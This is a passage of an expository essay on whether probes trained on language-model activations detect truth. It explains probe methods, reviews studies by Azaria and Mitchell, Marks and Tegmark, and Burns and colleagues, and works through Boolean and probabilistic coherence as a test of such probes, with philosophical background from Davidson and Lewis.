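# Logical coherence as evidence that a language model represents truth

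## Reading truth from a language model's internal states

A language model is a program that continues text, computing many thousands of numbers before it outputs each word. For some years, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to determine from those numbers alone whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Several probes score well, but researchers dispute whether they detect truth or something that happens to correlate with truth in the test sentences. One proposed way to tell is to check whether a probe's readings are logically consistent. If a probe detects truth, its readings for a sentence and its negation should be opposite, and its reading for "A and B" should follow from its readings for A and for B.

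### Tokens, layers and activations

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in every layer. The first, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the second, a small neural network processes each token's list separately. After the final layer, the last token's list alone determines the output, which is a probability for each possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

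An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A sentence of ten tokens therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers. Each activation can be thought of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where sentences that the model processes in similar ways lie near each other.

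Most researchers read only the activation at the last token of the sentence, often the full stop. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At the word "Paris" in "Paris is in France", the model has not yet processed the country, so only later activations, such as the one at the last token, can depend on whether the sentence is true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, checked this by transplanting activations. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples of judging a statement true or false, then asked it to judge a third, false statement, that Chicago is in Canada. In a second run, they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They copied the activation at a single token and layer from the true run into the false run and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying made a difference in three places: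 the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as holding information about the whole statement, and they suggest that this includes its truth.

Studies differ on which layer is best to probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest probe accuracy in the middle layers of every model it covers. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the task, since simple facts are readable in early layers but arithmetic only in much later ones.

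### How a probe works

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the probability that a sentence with activation h is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ is the average activation over the training sentences and w is the list of weights. The probe has no access to the words of the sentence. To train it, researchers feed the model many sentences labelled true or false, record the activations and adjust w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Geometrically, w is an arrow in activation space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true sentences lie towards its head and false ones towards its tail.

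Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. "Paris is in France" gives (3, 1) and "Tokyo is in Japan" gives (5, 3), while the false sentences "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" give (1, 1) and (−1, 3). The true sentences average (4, 2) and the false ones (0, 2). A quick way to get w is to subtract the false average from the true one, which gives (4, 0). Marks and Tegmark found this method about as accurate as step-by-step training. The second number, which in this example varies only with the city, gets a weight of zero. The overall average μ is (2, 2). If a new sentence, "Rome is in Italy", has activation (2.5, 6), subtracting μ leaves (0.5, 4). The weighted sum is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives the sentence an 88 percent probability of being true. "Rome is in Peru", at (1, 6), gets about 2 percent.

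The obvious way to grade a probe is by its accuracy, the share of sentences it puts on the right side of some threshold, usually 0.5. Many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 means the probe separates true from false almost perfectly but gives the false sentences the higher scores.

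### The experiment of Azaria and Mitchell

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, using reference tables for five of them. For example, a row of the table of chemical elements gave the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gave the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites. Two people checked these sentences, and the 48 that either person questioned were removed.

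Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, and repeated this with each topic held out, for five layers in each of two models, OPT-6.7b and LLAMA2-7b. Learning which cities belong to which countries would not help the probe classify statements about animals. The accuracies at the best layer for each model were as follows.

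| Test topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7b (layer 20) | LLAMA2-7b (layer 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Since half of the sentences were true, guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. The averages slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the layer was chosen using the test results, but they are still well above the results of the alternatives that Azaria and Mitchell tried on OPT-6.7b. Showing the model a few labelled examples before asking it about a statement gave 54 percent, as did the same kind of probe on sentence encodings from BERT, an older and smaller language model. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probe, its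 accuracy on the training sentences fell from 86 to 63 percent. This suggests that the probe has too little capacity to memorise arbitrary labels and had found a real pattern in the activations.

Azaria and Mitchell then tested the probes on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. At layer 28, accuracy was 64 percent and AUROC was 0.76. The accuracy figure understated how well the probes ranked the sentences, because they classified too many as true. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 on average, a value chosen using part of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71 percent.

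### Why a high score is not enough

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the models internally represent whether a statement is accurate. The test with shuffled labels shows that some pattern in the models' internal states correlates with truth, but it doesn't show which pattern it is.

In the toy example, the first number in each activation could measure how closely the model associates the two names instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris" and "France" appear together in text much more often than "Paris" and "Japan", so every activation would be the same, and so would the probe and its score. Testing the probe on a new topic would not help much to distinguish association from truth, since the two also go together for companies and their headquarters. Marks and Tegmark name close association as a property that a model might represent instead of truth. They also measured a related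 property, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement as a piece of text. Its correlation with truth was 0.85 on plain sentences about cities and 0.95 on sentences giving the English meaning of Spanish words.

Better controls can rule out some of these confusions. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the text itself. If the floor is as high as the probe's score, the score is no evidence that the model has worked anything out. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison with BERT serves a similar purpose, and its score of 54 percent makes it unlikely that crude features of the wording explain their results. But a floor of this kind does little to rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting some other property that takes knowledge to recognize, such as whether a statement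 is widely believed.

Herrmann and Levinstein trace this harder part of the problem to the labels. To train or grade a probe, someone has to know which sentences are true. The sentences must therefore be settled, factual and unambiguous, which excludes "humans have free will" along with much of philosophy, economics and unfinished science. Among the remaining sentences, truth coincides with other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein list being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. Researchers can separate a few of these from truth by adding the right sentences, such as popular misconceptions, which are widely believed and false. Scientific acceptance is harder to separate, because that would require a true sentence that scientists do not accept, and nobody can label such a sentence with confidence.

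Even a highly accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that were almost perfect on sentences about cities from layer 4 onwards. According to their analysis, the probes at layer 4 may be detecting a surface feature of the sentence, before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

### What it would mean to represent truth

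Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses that tag together with other information to determine what to write. The tag can be wrong, so a model that tags "Tiztoutine is in Niger" as true (the town is in Morocco) may represent truth perfectly well but be mistaken about geography. For the same reason, even an ideal probe would not reach perfect accuracy on a model with gaps in its knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that such gaps explain the weak results on chemical elements and animals, although accuracy figures can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the probe is bad.

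Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict the next word might track truth as a means to that goal. In their view, sceptics who think next-word prediction rules this out confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether tracking truth helps a model predict text is therefore an empirical question.

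Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, described one way a language model could come to represent truth. If false claims cluster, a model that detects one can expect more of them and predict the following text better. In a corpus of news articles with labels for events, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. These labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so they are only a loose stand-in for false claims. They then trained a very small model on artificial examples, each containing two facts that were either both correct or both random. The model memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a linear separation between true and false examples appeared in its activations,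 and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence in the memorised answer after a false statement.

Llama-3-8B, a full-sized model, behaves in a way that is compatible with the small model's results. When two false sentences preceded a statement instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct last word fell by a factor of about 4.5, and shifting the activations along the direction from false to true tended to raise it again. This counters the claim that a text predictor could have no use for truth. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because in the small model's artificial training text, the "true" attribute of a subject is just the one that appears with it most often. The small model could have done equally well by tracking what its training text usually says.

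Since accuracy cannot carry the case alone, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a representation that deserves to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings respect the logical relations between sentences, and extend to compound sentences as well as simple ones.
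- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on the representation in the way that it would depend on a belief.

Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on the first criterion but failed the simplest case of the second, because they were no longer accurate when the word "not" was inserted.

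## What it means for a measurement of truth to respect logic

Discovering that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on negated sentences required knowing which sentences were true. A probe's logical consistency can be checked without that knowledge. If a probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, at least one of the classifications is wrong. Boolean coherence makes this check exact and extends it to sentences built with "not", "and" and "or".

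### Coherent yes/no readings

Let v(A) be the reading that a probe gives to sentence A: 1 if the probe classifies the sentence as true, 0 if it classifies it as false. (A probe that outputs probabilities yields such readings once researchers set a threshold.) The readings are Boolean coherent if, for all sentences A and B,

- v(not A) = 1 − v(A),
- v(A and B) = the smaller of v(A) and v(B),
- v(A or B) = the larger of v(A) and v(B).

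These are the truth tables written as arithmetic. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, so a 0 for either part makes the whole 0. "Or" is inclusive, so "A or B" is also true when both parts are. The rules also apply to compounds within compounds. If v(A) is 1 and v(B) is 0, then "A and B" gets 0 and "not (A and B)" gets 1. The readings for the atomic sentences therefore determine the reading of everything built from them.

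Coherent readings also respect inference. If a coherent probe classifies "A or B" and "not A" as true, then v(A) is 0 and the larger of v(A) and v(B) is 1. So v(B) must be 1, and the probe must classify B as true too. The claims that a coherent probe classifies as true form an ultrafilter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* defines an ultrafilter as a set that contains no contradiction, includes either the claim or its negation for every claim, and contains the conjunction of any two members and whatever follows from a member.

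None of this involves any facts about the world. Readings that put Paris in Japan can satisfy all three rules.

### Coherent probabilities

A threshold discards information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. For probabilities, two equations take the place of the rules above:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1,
- P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

To see why P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), suppose the probability is 0.5 that both sentences are true, 0.2 that only A is, 0.2 that only B is, and 0.1 that neither is. Then P(A) and P(B) are each 0.7, P(A and B) is 0.5, and P(A or B) is 0.9. Both sides equal 1.4, because each side includes the 0.5 twice and each 0.2 once.

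The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes that P(A and B) is not a function of P(A) and P(B), so the rule that "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values does not carry over to probabilities. When A and B each have a probability of 0.7, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how much the cases where A is true overlap with the cases where B is true.

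The two equations are also slightly too weak. A probe that gave every sentence 0.5 would satisfy them, as would one that gave every sentence the probability that it is false. The encyclopedia's axioms exclude both probes by requiring that every tautology (a sentence true by logic alone, such as "A or not A") has probability 1. The first probe gives "A or not A" 0.5, and the second gives it 0. With this requirement added, and all values between 0 and 1, the two equations amount to the standard laws of probability. Coherent yes/no readings are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

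A score for logical consistency can miss some violations. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), which studies language models' answers rather than probes, counts a violation of negation consistency only when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to more than 1. A model that affirms a statement with probability 0.1 and its negation with probability 0.2 gets a perfect score, although the two should add up to 1. The paper therefore defines a second score, commitment, which is the sum of the two probabilities.

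Checking sentences two at a time can also miss inconsistencies among three or more. Suppose a probe gives A, B and C a probability of 0.5 each, and gives 0 to "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". The probabilities for any two of the sentences are consistent, since exactly one of the two could be true. But if no two of the three can be true together, their probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that passing its own pairwise test for separate pairs does not establish that a single probability distribution could generate all of a model's measured probabilities. Yes/no readings don't have this problem, because the readings for the atomic sentences already fix a complete and consistent labelling.

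### Consistency, richness and paraphrase

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion is broader than the equations. It has three requirements, and a probe can meet one while failing another.

The equations express a requirement of consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the beliefs a probe measures be logically consistent, "or near enough", if they are yes/no beliefs, and that they follow the laws of probability if they are credences (degrees of belief).

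Richness requires the same probe to work on compound sentences. If it works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Without richness, consistency is a very weak requirement. Atomic sentences on unrelated subjects cannot contradict each other, so a probe that worked only on those would count as consistent whatever readings it gave. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests richness directly by applying truth probes to sentences joined with "and" and "or".

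The remaining requirement is that sentences with the same meaning should get the same reading. Some of this follows from the laws of probability, which give logically equivalent sentences equal probabilities. Swapping the two halves of the sentence about Paris and Proust should therefore not change the reading. But Herrmann and Levinstein also want "the cup is to the right of the dog" to get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Boolean logic treats these as two unrelated atomic sentences, so a probe could give one of them 1 and the other 0 without breaking any of the three rules. They are equivalent only because of what "left" and "right" mean. Herrmann and Levinstein include the requirement because a measurement of belief should depend on the state of affairs that a sentence describes, not on superficial features of the sentence.

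They don't expect any model to meet these demands perfectly, and they point out that human beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

One practical advantage of coherence over accuracy is that researchers can test it on questions nobody can answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and nobody knows which, but a probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the number is even" and 0.9 to "the number is odd" is incoherent.

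### Counting the coherent labellings

How much do the rules exclude? With two atomic sentences, it is possible to count exactly. Let A be "Paris is in France" and B be "Rome is in Peru". The sentences are logically independent, meaning that logic alone permits any combination of truth values, so the truth table has four rows:

| Row | A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | exactly one of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
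| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (the actual one) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Not", "and" and "or" can combine A and B into infinitely many sentences, but many of these are equivalent. For example, "not (A and B)" and "(not A) or (not B)" are true in the same rows of the truth table. If we count equivalent sentences as one proposition, each proposition is defined by the rows in which it is true. It can be true or false in each of the four rows, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 propositions, including the contradiction, which is true in no row, and the tautology, which is true in all four.

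A labelling gives each of the 16 propositions a 0 or a 1. Of the 65,536 (2^16) possible labellings, only four are coherent, and one of those four matches the facts. There are at most four because A and B can be labelled in only four ways, and the rules then determine the labels of the other 14 propositions. All four are coherent because each is a row of the truth table.

The requirements can also be added one at a time, using the equations for probabilities but allowing only the values 0 and 1:

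| Requirement added | Labellings left |
|---|---|
| None | 65,536 |
| A proposition and its negation get opposite readings | 256 |
| The readings of "X and Y" and "X or Y" add up to those of X and Y | 8 |
| The tautology gets 1 | 4 |
| The readings for A and B match the facts | 1 |

Requiring only that a proposition and its negation get opposite labels leaves 256 labellings, because the 16 propositions form eight such pairs and each pair can be labelled in two ways. This requirement removes more than 99 percent of the candidates, but 252 of the remaining 256 are still incoherent.

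The same reasoning works for any number n of independent atomic sentences. The truth table has 2^n rows, with one coherent labelling for each row. With three sentences, there are 8 rows and 256 propositions. There are then 2^256 possible labellings, a 78-digit number, and 8 of these labellings are coherent.

These numbers support two conclusions that pull in opposite directions. Coherence is very unlikely to come about by chance: if someone labelled the 16 propositions by tossing a coin, the labelling would be coherent once in 16,384 attempts. Actual experiments are less demanding than this, because they test only a few of the propositions. If researchers read only A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", there are 16 possible sets of readings and 4 are coherent, so a coin would pass one time in four. The test becomes severe through repetition. A coin would pass on ten unrelated pairs of sentences about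 once in a million attempts. (Probes are not coins, of course, and a surface feature can produce regular readings that random labels would not.)

The laws of logic don't determine which row of the truth table is the actual one. If France ceded Paris to Japan tomorrow, a different labelling would be true, but the same four would be coherent. Adding compound sentences doesn't help, because their readings follow from those for A and B and so can't eliminate any of the four. Adding independent atomic sentences increases the number of coherent labellings, to 1,048,576 for 20 sentences, while still only one is true. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly expect many structures other than belief to satisfy approximate coherence, even if researchers test a wider range of compounds. One such structure is "true at world w", where w need not be the actual world.

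### Telling "true" from "false"

Negation alone cannot show which of a probe's two answers means "true". If a probe's readings v(S) are consistent under negation, they remain consistent when the reading of every sentence S is flipped to 1 − v(S). For example, if A had 1 and "not A" had 0, A now has 0 and "not A" has 1, which are still opposite. A probe that detects truth and a probe that detects falsehood therefore do equally well on any test that uses only negation.

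Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels by using negation consistency. The method divides answers into two clusters but does not determine which cluster contains the true ones. For their evaluations, they calculated the accuracy treating each cluster in turn as the true one, and took the higher figure.

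Conjunction can reveal whether the readings are flipped. When every reading is flipped, "A and B" gets 1 if either part gets 1, which is how "or" should behave, and "A or B" gets 1 only if both parts do. For the sentences about Paris and Rome, the flipped readings are 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for "A and B". No coherent labelling allows this, because a conjunction cannot be true when one of its parts is false.

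In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how to use this to determine which cluster is true and which is false without any labels. If the probe puts two statements in different clusters, and the clusters correspond to truth and falsehood in either order, then one statement is true and the other is false. Joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the cluster containing the "and" sentence is the false cluster. The two statements have to come from different clusters because, if they have the same truth value, both compounds have that value too. All four sentences then end up in the same cluster, and the method can't determine whether it is the true or the false one.

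Burns and colleagues say that the procedure works in principle, as long as the model can take conjunctions. That condition matters because Boolean logic has a second symmetry. If "true" trades places with "false" and "and" trades places with "or" at the same time, every law still holds. If a model processed "and" as "or" and "or" as "and", the procedure would give the clusters the wrong names. A partial safeguard is to check the "and" sentence and the "or" sentence together. They should fall into different clusters, and if they regularly fall into the same one, the clusters do not correspond to truth and falsehood in either order. Researchers who are willing to use one label can identify the true cluster more easily, using a single sentence that everyone knows to be true.

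The equation P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) still holds when every probability p is reversed to 1 − p, even though it involves conjunction, because each side becomes 2 minus its old value. This is why eight labellings, the four coherent ones and their complete reversals, survived in the table above before the tautology had to get 1. To detect a reversal, researchers have to look at "and" and "or" separately, for instance by checking that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A.

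### Reversing only the atomic sentences

A probe can be coherent and still have truth backwards for atomic sentences, provided its readings for compound sentences follow from those reversed readings by the usual rules. Coherence does rule out a probe that reverses every reading, including those for compounds. The next table compares the two cases.

| Sentence | True value | Every reading flipped | Only atomic readings flipped |
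|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome is in Peru | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in France or Paris is not in France | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is coherent because it matches row 3 of the truth table, which describes a world where Paris is not in France and Rome is in Peru. A probe with these readings would be wrong about every atomic sentence but still pass every test of Boolean coherence.

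Any two different coherent labellings agree on exactly half of the propositions, so the probe in the last column is still right about 8 of the 16, including the claim that exactly one of the two sentences is true. A researcher who tested it only on compounds with "and" and "or" like the ones in the table would find no errors.

Researchers can use sentences whose truth values they already know to rule out coherent but false labellings. If they know that Paris is in France, they can eliminate two of the four coherent labellings, and if they also know that Rome is not in Peru, only the true one is left. Each independent atomic sentence whose truth value they know halves the number of coherent labellings. With 20 such sentences and 15 known answers, 32 coherent labellings remain, and they differ only over the five sentences that nobody has been able to label.

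## The argument from coherence to truth, premise by premise

Very few of the possible labellings are coherent, so if a probe's readings turn out to be coherent, something has to explain it. For Burns and colleagues, the natural explanation is truth, which has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". They used this claim to search for a truth direction without labels. It can also serve as a test of a probe that researchers found in some other way. That argument needs three premises:

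- Truth obeys the Boolean laws.
- A model that represents which atomic sentences are true will usually represent the truth of compound sentences accordingly.
- Surface features rarely obey the Boolean laws.

If the premises hold, a probe that detects truth is likely to give coherent readings, and one that detects a surface feature is unlikely to. Coherence is then evidence, though not proof, that the probe detects truth.

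### Three reasons to expect coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons why a representation should be coherent if it is to count as belief-like. These are reasons to expect coherence from a probe that measures belief, but they don't show that a coherent probe must be measuring belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence alone is too weak to show this.

One reason is theoretical. Formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) and decision theory (the study of rational choice) define degrees of belief over an algebra of propositions, a collection that includes the negation of every member and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. Both also generally hold that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like representation to help explain why language models are so successful, so they expect it to at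 least roughly fit the best account of rational belief.

Some arguments for the laws of probability are about people who bet. These don't transfer well to language models because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't receive its winnings. Other arguments are about accuracy, which matters to anything that makes predictions. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to both A and "not A", and we measure its error on each sentence by the squared distance from the right answer, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the total error is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Lowering both probabilities to 0.5 reduces the error to 0.50 whether or not A is true, so the system could make this improvement without learning anything about A. This shows that coherence would be useful to a model, but not that training produces it.

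Another reason is that researchers should get the same result when they measure the same belief in two slightly different ways. If the probe gives a high reading for "Paris is in France", they should be able to infer a low reading for "Paris is not in France" without running it again. This requirement applies to the probe as much as to the model, because a badly trained probe could give erratic readings even if the model's beliefs were perfectly coherent.

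The remaining reason is that coherence lets researchers interpret the model as having roughly one view of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a probe that gives very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence follows from the first, so its probability should be at least as high. If the readings were 0.95 and 0.3, researchers would have no good way to say what the model believes about the two numbers.

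### Why clashing attitudes would not count as beliefs

In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein connect their requirement to a stronger view, held by two philosophers, that nothing has beliefs unless its attitudes largely cohere. Davidson, in his 1970 essay *Mental Events*, explained the idea by comparing belief with length. Measuring length depends on the law that if rod a is longer than rod b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. Suppose someone compares three rods and finds that a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. No three numbers could represent those lengths. The observer might conclude that the law is false, but would then have no use for the concept of length. Or the comparison might be a bad test of length, or the rods might not be rigid. Davidson thought that nothing forces the observer to choose one of these answers over the others.

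Davidson held that beliefs depend on a pattern in a similar way. Nobody can assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because the content of each belief comes partly from its place among the others. If a man says that Paris is in France, immediately denies it, and then says that France is a kind of fruit and that cities have no location, it becomes doubtful that he has any belief about Paris. As Davidson put it, "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about". Assuming that people are largely consistent is therefore necessary as well as charitable, because nobody could identify their particular mistakes without that assumption.

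When a probe gives high readings for both A and "not A", a researcher can explain the result in much the same ways as the observer with the rods. The model may have no belief about A, the probe may be a poor test of belief, or A may be the wrong kind of sentence for the test.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing yet about his mind, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered that a system of beliefs, desires and meanings is Karl's if it fits, more or less, the common-sense principles about how people work. According to one principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spelled this out using expected utility, the value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Karl should do whatever has the highest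 expected utility, and this requires beliefs coherent enough for the comparison to make sense.

For example, suppose that Karl loses 1 unit of comfort if he carries an umbrella and 3 if he gets wet. If he gives rain a probability of 0.8, his expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 2.4, so he should take it. But suppose he also gives "it will not rain" a probability of 0.8. That implies a probability of 0.2 for rain and an expected loss of only 0.6, so he should leave it. His beliefs give him reason to do both, so we can't use them to explain why he does one and not the other.

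It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that such models have preferences, and a model's behaviour consists of probabilities for the next token, so Lewis's reason for coherence has less support in their case. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* also raises questions about how Davidson moves from the constraints on an interpreter to conclusions about belief itself. Even if incoherent beliefs are possible, an interpreter who has only behaviour to go on may need to assume coherence to get started, whereas researchers who can read a model's activations have other evidence.

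Neither Davidson nor Lewis thought coherence was enough. Davidson's interpreter looks for a theory on which the speaker is consistent and also "a believer of truths". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lists these as separate principles, coherence and correspondence. Lewis would conclude that a constraint was missing if someone proved to him that two different interpretations of Karl could fit all the known constraints perfectly. Coherence alone falls far short of that standard, since 20 independent atomic sentences have more than a million coherent labellings.

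### Does truth obey the Boolean laws?

Vague sentences are the obvious difficulty. If a man is 178 centimetres tall, neither "he is tall" nor "he is not tall" seems clearly true. Some logicians allow degrees of truth in such cases, so both sentences might have the value 0.5. On this approach, an "or" sentence takes the larger of its parts' values, so "he is tall or he is not tall" also gets 0.5. The laws of probability require it to get 1, so a probe that measured degrees of truth perfectly would violate them.

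Uncertainty produces a different pattern. Someone with no idea whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should give 0.5 to "the number is even", 0.5 to "the number is not even", and 1 to the claim that one or the other is true. A reading of 0.5 for a single sentence could mean that the sentence is half true or that the model is unsure, and the reading for the "or" sentence can help distinguish the two.

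Sentences that take something for granted also cause trouble. If Ann never smoked, "Ann has stopped smoking" is wrong, but "Ann has not stopped smoking" sounds almost as bad, so a probe that gives both low readings has not clearly failed. The longer negation, "It is not the case that Ann has stopped smoking", is easier to accept as true, so the test result may depend on how researchers phrase the negation.

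Burns and colleagues avoid these problems by claiming only that the answer to a "clear-cut" question can't be both yes and no. They leave questions without clear-cut answers to future work. The premise holds for sentences such as "Paris is in France".

One attraction of coherence is that researchers can test it where they have no labels. However, some unlabelled sentences are also vague, so the restriction rules them out. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of claims that cannot go into a test set include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". If a probe gave that sentence and its negation probabilities that added up to 0.8, the cause might be the vagueness of "broadly" rather than a flaw in the probe. Coherence remains a good test for questions that are unanswered but clear-cut, such as the one about the stars.

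### Does a model that knows the parts also know the whole?

People have beliefs and are not perfectly coherent, so a model could have beliefs even if a probe's readings are somewhat incoherent. Davidson and Lewis both allowed for some incoherence. Davidson thought only global confusion was unthinkable, and Lewis asked for beliefs that fit his principles "more or less".

A model may evaluate the parts of a sentence without combining the results. Burns and colleagues say that for their method to work, the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true and must actually do so while processing it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. Suppose a model processes "Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru" without being asked anything about it. To predict the next word, it may only need to detect that the second claim is odd. The activation at the last token might then reflect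 the truth of the second claim alone. If so, even a perfect truth probe would give "A and B" and "A or B" the same reading as B, and it would fail the test.

The model may also combine the parts of a compound sentence at a later layer than the one researchers probe. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more logically complex, and suggest that this is because working out "A and B" means judging A, then B, and then applying the conjunction. A probe at an early layer could therefore be right about atomic sentences and wrong about compounds whose truth the model represents a few layers later. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a method that reads different kinds of sentence at different layers, if researchers can systematically predict which layer to use for each kind. Otherwise, researchers could keep trying layers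 until some combination gave coherent readings by luck.

These objections mostly affect how to interpret incoherent readings. If a probe's readings for compound statements are incoherent, the probe may be detecting a surface feature, or it may be detecting truth in a model that has not combined the parts. Coherent readings don't have this ambiguity, and they still need an explanation even if models that track truth often fail to produce them.

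### Do surface features break the laws?

Sentence likelihood is the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence as a piece of text. It is a good test case because it often correlates with truth. A model calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Each of these is at most 1, so adding words can never make a text more probable. Suppose "Paris is in France" has a likelihood of one in ten million, and "or Rome is in Peru" has a one in a million chance of coming next. The whole text then has a likelihood of one in ten trillion. But if probabilities are coherent, "A or B" must be at least as probable as A, because it is true whenever A is.

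Likelihood also fails the negation test, because the likelihoods of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both tiny and add up to far less than 1. "A and B" does have a lower likelihood than A, as the laws of probability allow, but only because it is a longer sentence.

A probe might instead detect likelihood per word, which doesn't automatically fall as a sentence gets longer. Suppose such a probe, suitably scaled, gives 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.1 for "Rome is in Peru". Joining the two sentences with either "and" or "or" roughly averages the readings, giving about 0.5. Coherence requires at most 0.1 for the "and" sentence and at least 0.9 for the "or" sentence.

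Averaging satisfies one of the equations for coherent probabilities. P(A and B) + P(A or B) is 0.5 + 0.5, and P(A) + P(B) is 0.9 + 0.1, so both sides equal 1. A researcher who checked only that equation would miss the problem. To find it, they would also have to compare the readings with the limits for "and" and "or" separately.

The absence of the word "not" is a cruder feature than likelihood, but it does better on the simplest tests. A probe for this feature outputs 1 if a sentence contains no "not" and 0 otherwise. In the next table, A is "Paris is in France" and B is "Rome is in Italy". The third column gives the value that the truth tables require, given the probe's outputs for the parts.

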